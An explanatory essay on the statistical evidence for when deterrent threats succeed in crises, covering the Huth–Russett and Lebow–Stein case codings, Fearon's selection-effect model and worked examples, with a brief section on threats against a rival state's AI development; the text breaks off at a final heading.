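# When deterrent threats succeed in a crisis: the statistical evidence and what it implies for threats against a rival's AI development

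## What an immediate deterrence crisis is and how it is studied

Deterrence is the use of threats to keep someone from doing something. In international politics, it usually means one government trying to keep another from attacking. *What Deters and Why* (2018), a study by the American research organisation RAND, cites the political scientist Paul Huth's definition of deterrence as a policy of persuading an adversary, through the threat of military retaliation, that the costs of using force will outweigh the benefits.

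An immediate deterrence crisis begins when one state, the challenger, threatens to attack or to change the status quo in some other way, and another, the defender, threatens to resist. Such crises are uncommon, though they include confrontations that preceded both world wars and several from the Cold War. Since the 1980s, political scientists have collected cases and looked for what separates the threats that worked from those that failed. Huth and Russett (1984), in *What Makes Deterrence Work*, tested their ideas on 54 cases, and much of the debate since has relied on their later collection of 58.

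The 1961 Kuwait crisis is an example. On 19 June Britain promised military help if Kuwait's ruling family asked for it. *Gauging the Iraqi Threat to Kuwait in the 1960s* (Mobley 2001) recounts the history of this agreement. Six days later the Iraqi leader, Abdul Karim Qasim, claimed the whole country. Reports reached London that Iraqi armour was moving towards Basra, about 30 miles from the Kuwaiti border. The ruler of Kuwait asked for help on 30 June, and British troops landed the next morning, as Prime Minister Harold Macmillan told the House of Commons (Hansard 1961, the parliamentary record). Until that weekend Britain had one officer and five other ranks in Kuwait. A minister said in a Hansard answer that a reinforced brigade group with naval and air support would be in position by 6 July. Iraq did not invade, and the last British troops left in October, when an Arab League force took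 over.

### The main distinctions

General deterrence means keeping a rival from making a challenge at all, while immediate deterrence means keeping a challenger from acting on a threat it has already made. Britain's promise of 19 June was an attempt at general deterrence, which failed when Qasim made his claim. The landing on 1 July was an attempt at immediate deterrence.

It was also extended deterrence, because Britain was trying to prevent an attack on somebody else. The state or territory that a defender tries to protect is called its protégé. Direct deterrence aims to prevent an attack on the defender itself. The difference matters because few governments doubt that a state will fight for its own territory, but it is often unclear whether it will fight for a distant partner. Nearly all the statistical evidence from the Huth and Russett collections concerns extended deterrence.

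Compellence is the use of a threat to make a rival stop or undo something. The economist Thomas Schelling coined the word, and in *The Art of Commitment* he distinguished compellence from deterrence by timing and initiative. A deterring state can make its preparations and wait, since the overt act is up to its opponent. A state trying to compel has to move first, and it needs a deadline, because without one the target can keep putting off compliance. It often has to keep up the punishment until the target gives in. In one of Schelling's examples, a driver who parks across the road leaves the other driver to decide whether to collide, while a driver who threatens to ram a parked car unless it moves must somehow arrange to be unable to stop. Compliance can also be hard to define, since "stop" is a clear demand but "go back" doesn't specify how far.

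British troops reached Kuwait before any Iraqi forces, so their task was still to deter an invasion. If Iraqi tanks had reached Kuwait town first, the same brigade would have had to force them out. Macmillan recognized this danger, and told the Commons how hard it was to stay out of a territory until the last moment without intervening too late to be useful.

A deterrent threat can work by denial, convincing the attacker that the attack would fail, or by punishment, convincing it that even a successful attack would leave it worse off. Troops in the invader's path are mainly a means of denial, though they also make a wider war more likely. *What Deters and Why* notes that most real strategies mix the two.

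Credibility and resolve are easily confused. Fearon's *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (2002) follows the classical usage, in which a threat is more credible the more likely the other side thinks the threatener is to carry it out. Credibility therefore depends on the other side's beliefs, whereas resolve is a state's actual willingness to fight rather than concede the issue. A rival cannot observe resolve directly. Macmillan, for example, told the Commons that he and his colleagues had found the decision to send troops difficult, and Qasim could not have known beforehand what they would decide. A determined government may therefore fail to convince anyone, and a bluffing one may succeed. *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis* (Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues, 2024) uses "threat credibility" more broadly, to cover beliefs about a state's military capabilities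 as well as its resolve. The narrower sense has the advantage that it can be expressed as a single probability.

### The crisis as four moves

Fearon (1994), in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, reduces a crisis to a sequence in which the two sides take turns:

1. The challenger threatens, or leaves the status quo alone.
2. The defender answers with a show of force or a warning, or offers no resistance.
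3. The challenger acts on its threat, or backs off.
4. If the challenger has acted, the defender fights, or gives way.

General deterrence fails at the first move, when the challenger threatens. The defender answers at the second, and immediate deterrence succeeds or fails at the third, when the challenger decides whether to act. In 1961 Iraq made the first move and Britain the second, and the sequence stopped when Iraq stayed on its own side of the border. The fourth move, Britain's response to an attack, never came, but expectations about it shaped the earlier moves, because a challenger deciding whether to act has to guess what the defender would do next.

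Each side's choices in this model depend on how much it values the disputed issue, how it expects to fare in a war, and what Fearon calls audience costs, the penalties that leaders suffer at home if they make a public threat and then back down. If leaders could back down without penalty, a bluffing government would make a threat as readily as a determined one, so the threat would give the other side no information. Audience costs give a bluffing government a reason not to make the threat.

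Suppose, though, that each government knew exactly how the other valued every outcome. The challenger could then predict the fourth move before making the first. It would threaten if it knew the defender would eventually give way, and in that case the defender would not bother to resist. It would also threaten if it preferred war to the status quo, and then no response would stop it. Fearon concludes that with complete information, any counterthreat the defender makes will fail. Threats can work in a crisis only because challengers are unsure of the defender's resolve, which is why so much of the research is about what challengers believe and when they come to believe it.

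Fearon grants that real crises are messier than a two-player sequence. In 1961 the Security Council met and Saudi Arabia sent token support, and neither event fits the sequence. Fearon lists the Kuwait crisis as a deterrence success because Iraq threatened, Britain responded, and Iraq did not attack. But that outcome doesn't show whether Qasim ever intended to attack. Shortly before the British landing, Foreign Secretary Home told US Secretary of State Rusk that Iraqi military action could not be ruled out but that Britain had no evidence of preparations for it (*Message From Foreign Secretary Home to Secretary of State Rusk*). Alarming reports followed within days. Yet Mobley found that in mid-August Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee still could not confirm the movement of the armoured regiment that had caused much of the alarm. The British troops may have deterred an invasion or responded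 to a bluff.

### The challenger's choice as arithmetic

At the third move the challenger faces a gamble. If it attacks, the defender may fight, which means war, or may give way, which means the challenger gets what it wanted. If it holds off, the status quo continues. Signorino and Tarar (2006), in *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence*, write down the rule that a calculating challenger would follow. It attacks if

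p × U(war) + (1 − p) × U(defender gives way) > U(status quo)

Here p is the credibility of the defender's threat, meaning the probability, as the challenger sees it, that the defender would resist. U is utility, a number for how much the challenger values an outcome. Only the differences between utilities matter, so we can set the status quo at 0.

The following figures are invented. Let the challenger value the defender's giving way at 60 and a war at −40. If it puts the chance of resistance at 0.3, an attack is worth 0.3 × (−40) + 0.7 × 60 = 30. That beats 0, so it attacks. If a show of force raises its estimate to 0.8, an attack is worth −32 + 12 = −20, and it holds off. The tipping point is the value of p at which the two sides of the rule are equal:

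p = [U(defender gives way) − U(status quo)] / [U(defender gives way) − U(war)]

With these numbers it is 60/100, or 0.6. The table varies the example, keeping the value of the defender's giving way at 60.

| Invented situation | p | U(war) | Value of attacking | Value of holding off | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance looks unlikely | 0.3 | −40 | 30 | 0 | Attack |
| Resistance looks likely | 0.8 | −40 | −20 | 0 | Hold off |
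| Resistance is a coin toss, but war has become costlier | 0.5 | −70 | −5 | 0 | Hold off |
| Resistance looks likely, but the challenger minds war less | 0.8 | −10 | 4 | 0 | Attack |
| Backing off would humiliate the challenger | 0.65 | −40 | −5 | −10 | Attack |

The fourth row shows that credibility alone does not determine whether a threat works, since the same threat can stop one challenger and fail to stop another. A challenger that prefers war to the status quo will attack at any value of p. In the last row, the challenger expects to lose by attacking but attacks anyway, because its own earlier threat has made retreat worse.

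A defender can therefore try to change either the challenger's estimate of p or the value of war, and troops on the spot may affect both. In Kuwait, the effect on p was probably larger. Macmillan admitted that the Iraqi forces at Basra, if well handled, would be a serious menace even with the British in place, so the landing did not guarantee that an invasion would be defeated. But it did make it very hard to imagine Britain staying out of the fighting if Iraq invaded.

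Researchers cannot observe a government's utilities directly, so Signorino and Tarar split each utility into a part that outsiders can estimate from facts such as military strength and a private part that is treated as random. The rule then gives a probability of attack instead of a yes or no. The larger the random part, the closer that probability is to 50 percent.

### How to read the statistical results

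Most studies take a more direct route from facts to probabilities. For every crisis the researcher records the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure, along with measurements such as the ratio of forces. A logit model gives each measurement a weight, adds the weighted measurements and a constant into a score, and converts the score into a probability along an S-shaped curve:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

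The weights are called coefficients, and a computer finds the set that makes the recorded outcomes most probable. A positive coefficient means that success becomes more likely as the measurement rises, with the other measurements held fixed. A probit model works the same way but uses a slightly different curve, taken from the normal distribution. Its coefficients are on a smaller scale, so comparing them directly with logit coefficients is a mistake.

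Logit coefficients are easier to understand as odds ratios. The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a probability of 80 per cent means odds of 4 to 1. When a measurement rises by one unit, the model multiplies the odds by the odds ratio, which is e raised to the power of the coefficient. Fearon reports an equation for the 58 crises that gives the immediate balance a coefficient of 1.28. The immediate balance is the ratio of the defender's and protégé's forces at the scene to the challenger's. Since e^1.28 is about 3.6, moving from equal forces to a two-to-one advantage multiplies the odds of success by about 3.6. The probability of success rises by a smaller factor, for example from 50 to 78 per cent or from 90 to 97 per cent.

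The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary across fresh sets of crises drawn from the same process. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The standard error on the immediate balance is 0.63, so the interval for its odds ratio runs from about 1.05, which is next to no effect, to about 12. The coefficient for the defender's possession of nuclear weapons is 1.36, with a standard error of 1.00. The odds ratio is 3.9, but its interval runs from 0.55 to 28, so nuclear weapons might nearly halve the odds of success or multiply them many times over.

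By convention, researchers call a coefficient statistically significant if an estimate at least that far from zero would turn up less than one time in twenty when the true effect is zero. The nuclear coefficient is not significant, since Fearon puts that chance at slightly under one in five. Huth had dropped the variable for this reason, but an insignificant result in a small sample is weak evidence that a factor makes no difference. Fearon rightly objected that the data held too little information to say much either way, because the defender had nuclear weapons in only 15 of the 58 crises.

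About sixty cases is a small sample, so the estimates are imprecise. Deterrence succeeded in 34 of the 58 cases by Huth and Russett's count, or 59 per cent, and even that simple average has a 95 per cent interval of 46 to 71 per cent. Fearon's equation estimates seven coefficients from the same 58 outcomes, only 24 of which were failures. When he limited a similar analysis to the 24 crises after 1945, no coefficient was significant even at the 10 per cent level. Standard errors shrink roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so halving them would take about 230 comparable crises. Larger collections exist, but researchers tend to use them to study a different question. Beardsley and colleagues analysed 300 international crises between 1963 and 2019, with or without a protégé, to see whether states responded to one another's opening moves with violence.

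Signorino and Tarar raise a problem that more cases would not solve. They argue that an ordinary logit does not suit a contest in which each side anticipates the other. War requires the challenger to attack and the defender to fight. There is no war if the challenger attacks because it is certain the defender will give way, or if it holds back because it fears war and is certain the defender will fight. War is most likely between these extremes, so a factor that makes the defender more willing to fight can first raise the probability of war and then lower it. A standard logit gives each factor one fixed coefficient, so increasing that factor can only move the probability in one direction. They therefore fit the challenger's decision rule itself to the data.

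### Why the question now arises for AI

Some strategists propose that states deter one another from pursuing dangerous AI projects by threatening to disable those projects. Much like the challenger in a deterrence crisis, the government running such a project would have to weigh how likely an attack is, how much damage it would do, and what the government would lose by stopping. The historical collections contain no crisis of this kind, so any judgment about such a threat has to draw on disputes over territory and troops. Those disputes are an imperfect match because a threat meant to halt a project already under way is compellence in Schelling's sense, and the state making it would usually be protecting itself rather than a protégé.

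## Deciding which crises count and whether deterrence worked

Estimates of whether a threat will work usually start from a base rate, the share of comparable past threats that worked. For immediate deterrence, that share is 59 per cent in the best-known collection but at most 20 per cent in a recoding of largely the same crises. The two research teams disagreed mainly about which crises involved an attempt at deterrence.

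### How the collections were built

In 1963 Bruce Russett, a political scientist at Yale, published an early count of 17 crises between 1935 and 1961 in which a major power openly threatened a smaller state and another power had given some sign that it would protect that state. Even an ambiguous official statement about using force, or a supply of arms or advisers, counted as a sign. The challenger pressed on in eleven crises and held back in six, including Iran, Berlin and Quemoy-Matsu, a success rate for deterrence of 35 per cent.

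For their 1984 study of 54 cases from 1900 to 1980, Huth and Russett searched existing lists of wars and disputes, histories of particular crises, and newspaper indexes, and kept only cases in which each side had made an open threat. They excluded the 1950 Korean crisis, which Russett had earlier counted as a failure of deterrence, because the United States had made no open deterrent threat on South Korea's behalf before the North attacked.

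The final list of 58 crises, from 1885 to 1983, appeared in Huth (1988), in *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War*, and in a companion article with Russett. Besides adding cases to the 1984 collection, Huth and Russett removed Italy's 1935 attack on Ethiopia. They had come to think that British naval movements in the Mediterranean were precautions against an Italian attack on the fleet, which left a single verbal warning as Britain's only deterrent effort.

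The rules for the 58 come down to three:

1. Someone among the challenger's political or military leaders must have been recommending or considering force, and this must have left a trace in official statements or military movements.
2. The defender must have answered with a threat of force on the protégé's behalf before serious fighting began. If the threat came only after some 200 to 250 deaths, Huth and Russett treated it as compellence and left the case out.
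3. Deterrence failed if the challenger used force beyond that threshold, or if the defender made substantial concessions under the threat of force. Otherwise it succeeded.

By these rules deterrence succeeded 34 times and failed 24 times. Under the third rule, a case can count as a failure without an attack. But Signorino and Tarar, who reuse the data, describe all 24 failures as attacks by the challenger, and divide them into wars and capitulations according to whether the defender fought.

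The death threshold also produces some surprising successes. Syria sent forces into Jordan in 1970, but Huth and Russett count Israel's threat as a success because the intervention stayed below the threshold. The scoring also depends on which action the defender was supposed to be deterring. Alexander George and Richard Smoke, in their case studies of American policy, scored the Berlin blockade of 1948 as a failure of deterrence. Huth and Russett score it as a success because they were asking only about the use of military force. They left out the Cuban missile crisis for the same reason.

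None of the three rules requires proof that the threat was why the challenger held back. Huth and Russett conceded in 1984 that nobody could establish this definitively, though they judged it largely true of every success on their list.

### Lebow and Stein's recoding

Lebow and Stein (1990) were not satisfied and researched the cases again for *Deterrence*. They had students code the cases independently, then met with them to settle discrepancies. By their definition, a defender practises deterrence only if it specifies the behaviour it will not accept, publicises its commitment to punish or restrain offenders, shows its resolve to do so, and has the means. The challenger must also have seriously intended to attack. They argued that troop movements could not establish this intent, because governments move troops for many purposes, and that a researcher needed other historical evidence, read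 in context. In practice, they relied heavily on documents.

Lebow and Stein examined 67 cases from the two collections, including 51 of the final 58, and accepted ten. Fearon puts the number they rejected at 53 in one place and 43 in another, and a few more had too little evidence to code. They made most of the rejections because they found no persuasive evidence that the challenger meant to attack, or that the defender meant to fight. They also relabelled eight cases as compellence because they judged that the defender was trying to reverse something rather than prevent it.

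Lebow and Stein first counted eight failures and three successes among the surviving cases, a total of eleven because they had split the Munich crisis of 1938 in two. They later recoded Munich as a single failure. The two remaining successes were Egypt's attempt in May 1967 to deter an Israeli attack on Syria, which held for about a week, and an American warning to Turkey in 1964 not to invade Cyprus. The Cyprus case was doubtful by Huth and Russett's rules, since the United States had threatened to suspend economic aid rather than to use force. Lebow and Stein concluded that successes were "uncommon, partial, and tenuous". Their psychological explanation was that leaders with a strong motive to challenge tend to ignore a counterthreat or react violently to it.

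Huth and Russett (1990), in *Testing Deterrence Theory*, accepted that a challenger's intentions mattered but rejected Lebow and Stein's way of identifying them. The necessary documents are not available for a number of cases, and Lebow and Stein had given no explicit rules that another researcher could apply without knowing how each crisis ended. They had also counted a case as an attempt at deterrence only if the defender had demonstrated its resolve, which made one of the supposed causes of success part of the definition of an attempt.

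Huth and Russett's most important objection was that looking only at serious challengers introduces bias. They wrote that this approach suits a study of how leaders with strong motives misjudge risk, but is the wrong way to choose cases for testing what makes deterrence succeed. An attack is itself strong evidence that the challenger meant to attack, but if the challenger holds back, the researcher has to find a war plan or the minutes of a meeting, and a government that was deterred early may never have written either. Requiring documentary evidence of intent will therefore tend to exclude successes more readily than failures.

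That cannot be the whole explanation, because the recoding also removed failures. Lebow and Stein must have examined at least 17 of the 24 failures among the 58 cases, and they kept only ten cases in total, so they dropped at least seven failures. Fearon explains the low success rate among the remaining cases by how states choose which crises to enter.

Huth and Russett were less consistent than their reply suggests. They too had dropped cases when new evidence indicated that the supposed challenger never intended to attack, and they had consulted historians to separate bluffs from real intentions. Yet elsewhere they argued that a valid sample should include bluffs. The dispute was therefore about the burden of proof as well as the choice between behaviour and documents. Huth and Russett accepted a public threat as real unless evidence contradicted it, whereas Lebow and Stein required confirming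 evidence.

### Some disputed crises under both standards

The 1961 Kuwait crisis fairly easily passes Huth and Russett's tests for a deterrence success, because both sides made open threats and Iraq neither invaded nor extracted a concession. But Lebow and Stein judged that Qasim's threat "was probably a bluff". If so, there was no attack to deter, and the crisis drops out of the calculation because it is neither a success nor a failure.

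British records are inconclusive. London could not confirm the reported Iraqi preparations. This supports Lebow and Stein, but only weakly, because it does not show that Qasim was bluffing. It also makes a standard based on behaviour hard to apply, since a researcher has to know whether the behaviour took place.

Fearon points out that a threat can prevent concessions as well as attacks. Without British troops, Kuwait's ruler might have tried to avoid a war by giving Iraq some of what it wanted, and a challenger can prefer concessions to fighting. If that was the likely alternative, British deterrence achieved something even if Iraq would never have invaded. Lebow and Stein's formal definition allows for this because it covers "a proscribed action" as well as an attack, but they often coded cases as if only an attack counted.

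The evidence of intent is much better for Munich. Hitler did want to attack Czechoslovakia, and the prospect of war with Britain and France seems to have helped dissuade him. But the two powers also conceded the Sudetenland under threat of force. Deterrence worked if success only required that Germany not attack, but it failed if success also required that Germany not get what it demanded by threatening to. Both teams eventually called the case a failure, though Lebow and Stein had first called it a partial success.

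The table adds four cases to these two.

| Crisis | Challenger, protégé and defender | Huth and Russett | Lebow and Stein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanak, 1922 | Turkey, Greece, Britain | Success | Failed compellence |
| Munich, 1938 | Germany, Czechoslovakia, Britain and France | Failure | Partial success, later failure |
| Turkey, 1946 | Soviet Union, Turkey, United States | Success | Not a deterrence encounter |
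| Kuwait, 1961 | Iraq, Kuwait, Britain | Success | Not a deterrence encounter |
| Syria, 1967 | Israel, Syria, Egypt | Failure | Short-lived success |
| Jordan, 1970 | Syria, Jordan, Israel | Success | Successful compellence |

For Turkey in 1946, Lebow and Stein relied on histories that describe Soviet pressure as diplomatic and mention no impending attack. Huth and Russett relied on British intelligence reports of Soviet military movements that March, and added that what Turkish and American officials believed about Soviet intentions was irrelevant to whether there had been a threat. The disagreement over Chanak was about what Britain was trying to do. Lebow and Stein saw a failed attempt to make Turkish forces withdraw, while Huth and Russett saw a successful attempt to prevent an attack. Both descriptions can be true of the same week, and Huth and Russett insisted that several of the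 cases Lebow and Stein had relabelled as compellence also involved deterrence.

Better archives would resolve some of these disputes but probably not most of them. *Dancing in the Dark* (2023), a report from the Hague think tank HCSS, explains that an attack may fail to occur because the adversary never intended one, lacked the means or the resolve, or held back for reasons unrelated to the threat. Similar arguments continue over nuclear crises. In *Contrasting Views on How to Code a Nuclear Crisis* (2019), an exchange about a classification by Bell and Macdonald, the critics argue that the balance of resolve is basically impossible to code in advance.

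The recoding is less damaging to deterrence theory than its low success rate suggests. *Practicing Coercion* re-examines both teams' codings with Boolean logic to test which conditions were necessary for deterrence to succeed and which combinations were sufficient. In this analysis, Lebow and Stein's data support the theory's core hypotheses more strongly than the data its proponents compiled. A low success rate is compatible with the theory if the conditions it requires for success were usually missing.

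### Choosing a base rate

Accepting Huth and Russett's coding still leaves several base rates to choose from. Fearon breaks the 58 cases down by the power of the two sides and, for cases after the Second World War, by whether the defender had nuclear weapons.

| Group of crises | Cases | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 1885–1983 | 58 | 34 | 59% |
| Before 1946 | 34 | 20 | 59% |
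| 1946 and later | 24 | 14 | 58% |
| Minor-power challenger, major-power defender | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| All other pairings | 38 | 16 | 42% |
| 1946 and later, nuclear defender | 15 | 12 | 80% |
| 1946 and later, non-nuclear defender | 9 | 2 | 22% |
| Cases accepted by Lebow and Stein | 10 | At most 2 | At most 20% |

Fearon's article gives 16 successes in 34 cases, or 47 per cent, for the other pairings, but taking 20 cases from 58 leaves 38, which makes the rate 42 per cent. That is not far from the 35 per cent in Russett's 1963 study, where the challengers were all major powers. Much of the apparent improvement between the 1963 and 1988 studies may therefore come from adding crises in which a small state challenged a large one.

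The 90 per cent should not be read as the effect of being a great power, because this group contains many of the cases that Lebow and Stein doubted most, including Kuwait and Serbia's two confrontations with Austria-Hungary and Germany before the First World War. They argued that Serbia wanted diplomatic support, above all from Russia, and did not seriously intend to fight. The success rates for the smaller groups are also very imprecise. For two successes in ten cases, a 95 per cent confidence interval suited to small samples runs from about 3 to 56 per cent.

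A rough calculation shows how much rests on the doubtful successes. Let s be the share of the 34 successes in which the challenger would have attacked, or won a concession, had there been no deterrent threat. If we discard the remaining successes and keep all 24 failures, the success rate becomes

34s / (34s + 24)

If all 34 successes were real (s = 1), the rate is 59 per cent. If half were real, it is 17 out of 41, or 41 per cent, and if a quarter were, it is 26 per cent. The rate would fall to 20 per cent if only six were real. That seems too pessimistic, because several of the cases involved visible military preparations, but nobody has measured s, and a value near one half would be hard to rule out.

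The right rate depends on what the estimate is for. An adviser who wants to know whether an attack or a forced concession will follow an exchange of threats should start near 59 per cent, or near the rate for a suitable subgroup. The comparison group should include challengers who were bluffing, because during a crisis the adviser cannot read the challenger's files to find out whether it is. An adviser deciding whether to issue a threat needs to know how much difference the threat would make. The 59 per cent rate overstates that difference because it counts cases in which the challenger was never going to attack as successes for the defender.

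### What other collections can add

Danilovic's *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* (2001) introduced a new collection of confrontations between major powers over third states from 1895 to 1985. It uses stricter criteria for what counts as a deterrent threat and adds compromise as an outcome midway between success and failure. The third outcome seems useful for cases like Munich, where a coder limited to two would have to ignore either the concession or the attack that did not happen. Of the three outcomes, only compromise was strongly associated with the balance of power, a pattern that a study recording only success and failure would miss. The collection is of little use for studying crises like Kuwait, where a major power faced a minor one.

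The International Crisis Behavior project defines crises more broadly, as situations in which leaders perceived a threat to basic values, limited time to respond, and a heightened chance of military hostilities. A crisis can qualify without a protégé or a deterrent threat. The data are therefore good for studying how crises begin and how violent they become. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2024), for example, see some indication that the early stages are the most prone to escalation, because the two sides do not yet understand each other's red lines. But a crisis that ends peacefully in these data is not necessarily a deterrence success, because it may not have involved a deterrent threat. Coding leaders' perceptions also raises the same problem of evidence over which Huth and Russett disagreed with Lebow and Stein.

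The Militarized Interstate Disputes data, from the Correlates of War project, record explicit threats, displays and uses of military force by one state against another since 1816. The coding does not rely on perceptions. Huth and Russett used an early version to find candidate cases. Because the data cover so many pairs of states over so many years, researchers can compare pairs that had disputes with pairs that did not to study general deterrence. But many disputes are minor incidents, such as the seizure of a fishing boat, and the records do not establish whether a state that threatened force would have used it.

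None of these collections was designed around demands that a state stop or undo something. Sechser compiled *Militarized Compellent Threats* to cover such demands, arguing that empirical research had paid much more attention to deterrence. A separate list lets researchers compare the two kinds of threat, but its coders still have to decide whether a threat counts as deterrent or compellent, and the two teams could not agree on that for Chanak.

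## Allowing for the fact that states choose their crises

In Huth and Russett's 58 crises, deterrence succeeded slightly less often when the defender and protégé were allies, even though an alliance should make the defender's threat easier to believe and so more likely to work. Fearon's explanation is that challengers knew about the alliances before the crises began. Those whom an alliance frightened made no threat and never entered the data, and those who went ahead were unusually determined. This distortion is called a selection effect, and it arises because states choose which crises to enter, so the observed crises are not a random sample. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld report that scholars expect general and immediate deterrence to succeed for different reasons, and the selection effect is one reason to expect this.

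### The signalling model

Fearon's model has the four moves described earlier. Each government knows how much it values a war over the issue, but only the range within which its rival's value lies. Both know everything else, including how much a government would lose by backing down. The status quo is worth 0 to each side.

| How the crisis ends | Challenger gets | Defender gets |
|---|---|---|
| The challenger threatens and the defender gives way without answering | The issue | Loss of the issue |
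| The defender answers and the challenger backs off | An audience cost | A reward for a foreign policy success |
| The defender answers, the challenger acts, the defender gives way | The issue and a reward for facing the defender down | Loss of the issue and an audience cost |
| The defender answers, the challenger acts, the defender fights | Its value for war, lowered by the defender's preparations | Its value for war, raised by the same amount |

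It is easiest to start from the last move, when the defender chooses whether to fight or back down. Suppose, using invented figures, that the issue is worth 40 to the defender, that backing down after mobilizing costs it a further 15, and that mobilizing improves its prospects in a war by 5. A defender that had not mobilized would fight only if it valued war above −40. Once it has mobilized, it fights if it originally valued war above −60, because backing down now costs 55 and war has become 5 points better. Mobilizing in answer to a threat therefore makes some defenders willing to fight who would otherwise have backed down.

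A defender that would never fight may still answer a challenge as a bluff. In Fearon's model, a challenger that meets no answer always goes ahead, so a silent defender loses 40. A defender that bluffs gains 15 if the challenger retreats and loses 55 if it goes ahead. Bluffing therefore pays if the chance of retreat is above 15/70, or about 21 per cent. A reluctant defender will bluff against a challenger that is probably bluffing too, but not against one that seems set on war. Defenders that are willing to fight answer in either case.

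Challengers sort themselves in a similar way. The most determined threaten and then act regardless of the response, while the least determined don't challenge the status quo at all. Some of those in between try what Fearon calls a limited probe, threatening in the hope that nobody will resist and backing off if somebody does.

How many challengers make a threat depends on how likely they think the defender is to fight. Fearon assumes that the defender's value for war is equally likely to lie anywhere between −k and 0. If the defender values the issue at a, the chance that it prefers war to conceding is a/k, which is 40 per cent when a is 40 and k is 100. As that chance rises, fewer challengers make threats, so general deterrence is stronger. But those who still do are more determined on average and more likely to act after the defender responds, so immediate deterrence is more likely to fail.

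### Ten invented challengers

Suppose ten challengers differ only in how much they value the issue in dispute, from 10 for the first to 100 for the tenth, in steps of 10. War gives each an even chance of winning the issue but subtracts 50 from its payoff, so the expected payoff from war is −45 for the first challenger and 0 for the tenth. Backing off after the defender answers a threat has a payoff of −12. The defender would actually answer every threat and fight every attack, and once it has answered, the challenger is sure it would fight. Only q varies, which is the probability of an answer that the challengers expect beforehand.

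When the defender answers, the top three challengers attack, because war is worth −10, −5 and 0 to them and retreat is worth −12. The other seven would back off. A challenger who would back off makes a threat in the first place only if

(1 − q) × value of the issue − q × 12 > 0

For the top three, the value of war replaces the −12. The table counts the choices the ten make before the defender's commitment is visible, after a treaty makes it visible, and after further steps leave very little doubt about it.

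| Expected chance of an answer (q) | Make no threat | Threaten | Back off when answered | Attack | Success rate in crises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 67% |
| 0.85 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

The treaty stops five challengers from making threats, all of whom would have backed off anyway. The same three still attack, so the success rate falls from 67 to 25 per cent although the defender's threat is as firm as before. In the last row, the commitment has prevented eight crises and two attacks, but someone who studied only the crises that still occurred would conclude that it never works.

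The result depends on retreat carrying a penalty. Without one, all ten would threaten at any q below 1 because they could only gain by trying, and making the commitment visible would screen out none of them. Fearon's argument is therefore weakest where leaders can retreat without a penalty.

Fearon argues that the defender's greater credibility doesn't cancel out the challenger's greater determination. The challenger has already allowed for that credibility when deciding to threaten, so it has no further effect when the defender responds. In a particular crisis, with everything else the same, a more credible threat would still be more likely to work. Credibility goes with failure across crises because credible defenders tend to face more determined challengers, not because credibility causes failure.

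### Facts known before and after the challenge

Fearon's predictions therefore depend on when the challenger learns about the defender's power and interests. An ex ante indicator is a fact about power or interests known before the challenge, such as an alliance. An ex post indicator is a fact revealed after it, such as the forces the defender actually sends. The usual view, which guided most of Huth and Russett's hypotheses, is that the defender's strength and interest favour success no matter when the challenger learns of them.

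| Indicator | Effect on general deterrence | Association with success in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's interest, known beforehand | Helps | Negative |
| Defender's military strength, known beforehand | Helps | Positive |
| Interest or strength revealed during the crisis | None, since it comes too late | Positive |

Military strength seems at first to be an exception to the pattern, since a strong defender should also frighten off all but determined challengers. Fearon argues that challengers choose what to quarrel about as well as whether to quarrel. A weak state will avoid a strong defender's vital interests and pick an issue that the defender may not care about. Because it starts out doubting that the defender will respond, a firm response surprises it and often works. This is the same prediction as in the usual view, but Fearon attributes the challenger's retreat to its discovery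 that the defender cares about the issue, rather than to its being militarily weaker.

### The test on the 58 crises

If a fact known beforehand really measures the defender's interest, it should predict whether the defender fights. Only the 24 crises in which deterrence failed can be used to check this, because in the others the defender never had to choose. Fearon then looked at whether the same fact went with success or failure across all 58. A fact that predicts fighting should go with failure, and a fact that predicts giving way should go with success. So the two correlations should have opposite signs. (A correlation runs from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship.)

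| Link between defender and protégé | Correlation with the defender fighting (24 crises) | Correlation with deterrence succeeding (58 crises) | Signs reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance | +.17 | −.12 | Yes |
| Contiguity (common border or short sea crossing) | +.44 | −.17 | Yes |
| Trade | +.45 | +.02 | No |
| Arms transfers | −.20 | +.14 | Yes |

Three of the four signs reverse, but the correlations are weak. With 58 cases, a correlation must be at least about .26 from zero to be significant at the 5 per cent level, and none in the third column is close to that. The largest, for contiguity, accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in outcomes, and its 95 per cent interval runs from roughly −.41 to +.09. In the second column, only contiguity and trade are significant at the 5 per cent level. The pattern of signs is not very surprising either. If each sign had an independent 50 per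 cent chance of reversing, three or more of the four would reverse about 31 per cent of the time.

Fearon's fuller logit equation, which controls for the immediate balance and the defender's bargaining, gives alliances a coefficient of −7.27 with a standard error of 3.33. The estimate is statistically significant, but taken literally it means that an alliance divides the odds of success by more than 1,400, with a 95 per cent interval from about 2 to nearly a million. An estimate like this usually means that the equation has too many variables for the number of cases. Its sign may be right, but its size is too unreliable to use in a forecast.

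The arms result is also odd because defenders who had supplied a large share of a protégé's arms were somewhat less likely to fight for it, even though arming a protégé looks like a sign of commitment. Fearon suggests that a government may send weapons as an easier substitute when it would be reluctant to send troops. His examples are Portugal, which did not fight India for Goa in 1961; Spain, which did not support the Saharan republic against Morocco in 1975; and the Soviet Union, which did not join Vietnam's war with China in 1979. If challengers understood this, they would probe such defenders more freely, and unexpected resistance would often turn them back. That would explain why arms supply correlates positively with successful deterrence.

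All three examples are failures of deterrence, however, so they can illustrate why arms might predict giving way, but not why arms are associated with success. Signorino and Tarar, who modeled the challenger's and defender's choices together, using the same crises, also found that arms transfers are associated with a lower willingness to defend. But they found that the challenger's value for war is lower too, and suggest a simple reason, which is that a well-armed protégé is harder to attack. That may explain the +.14 without any selection.

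### Why minor powers so often backed down

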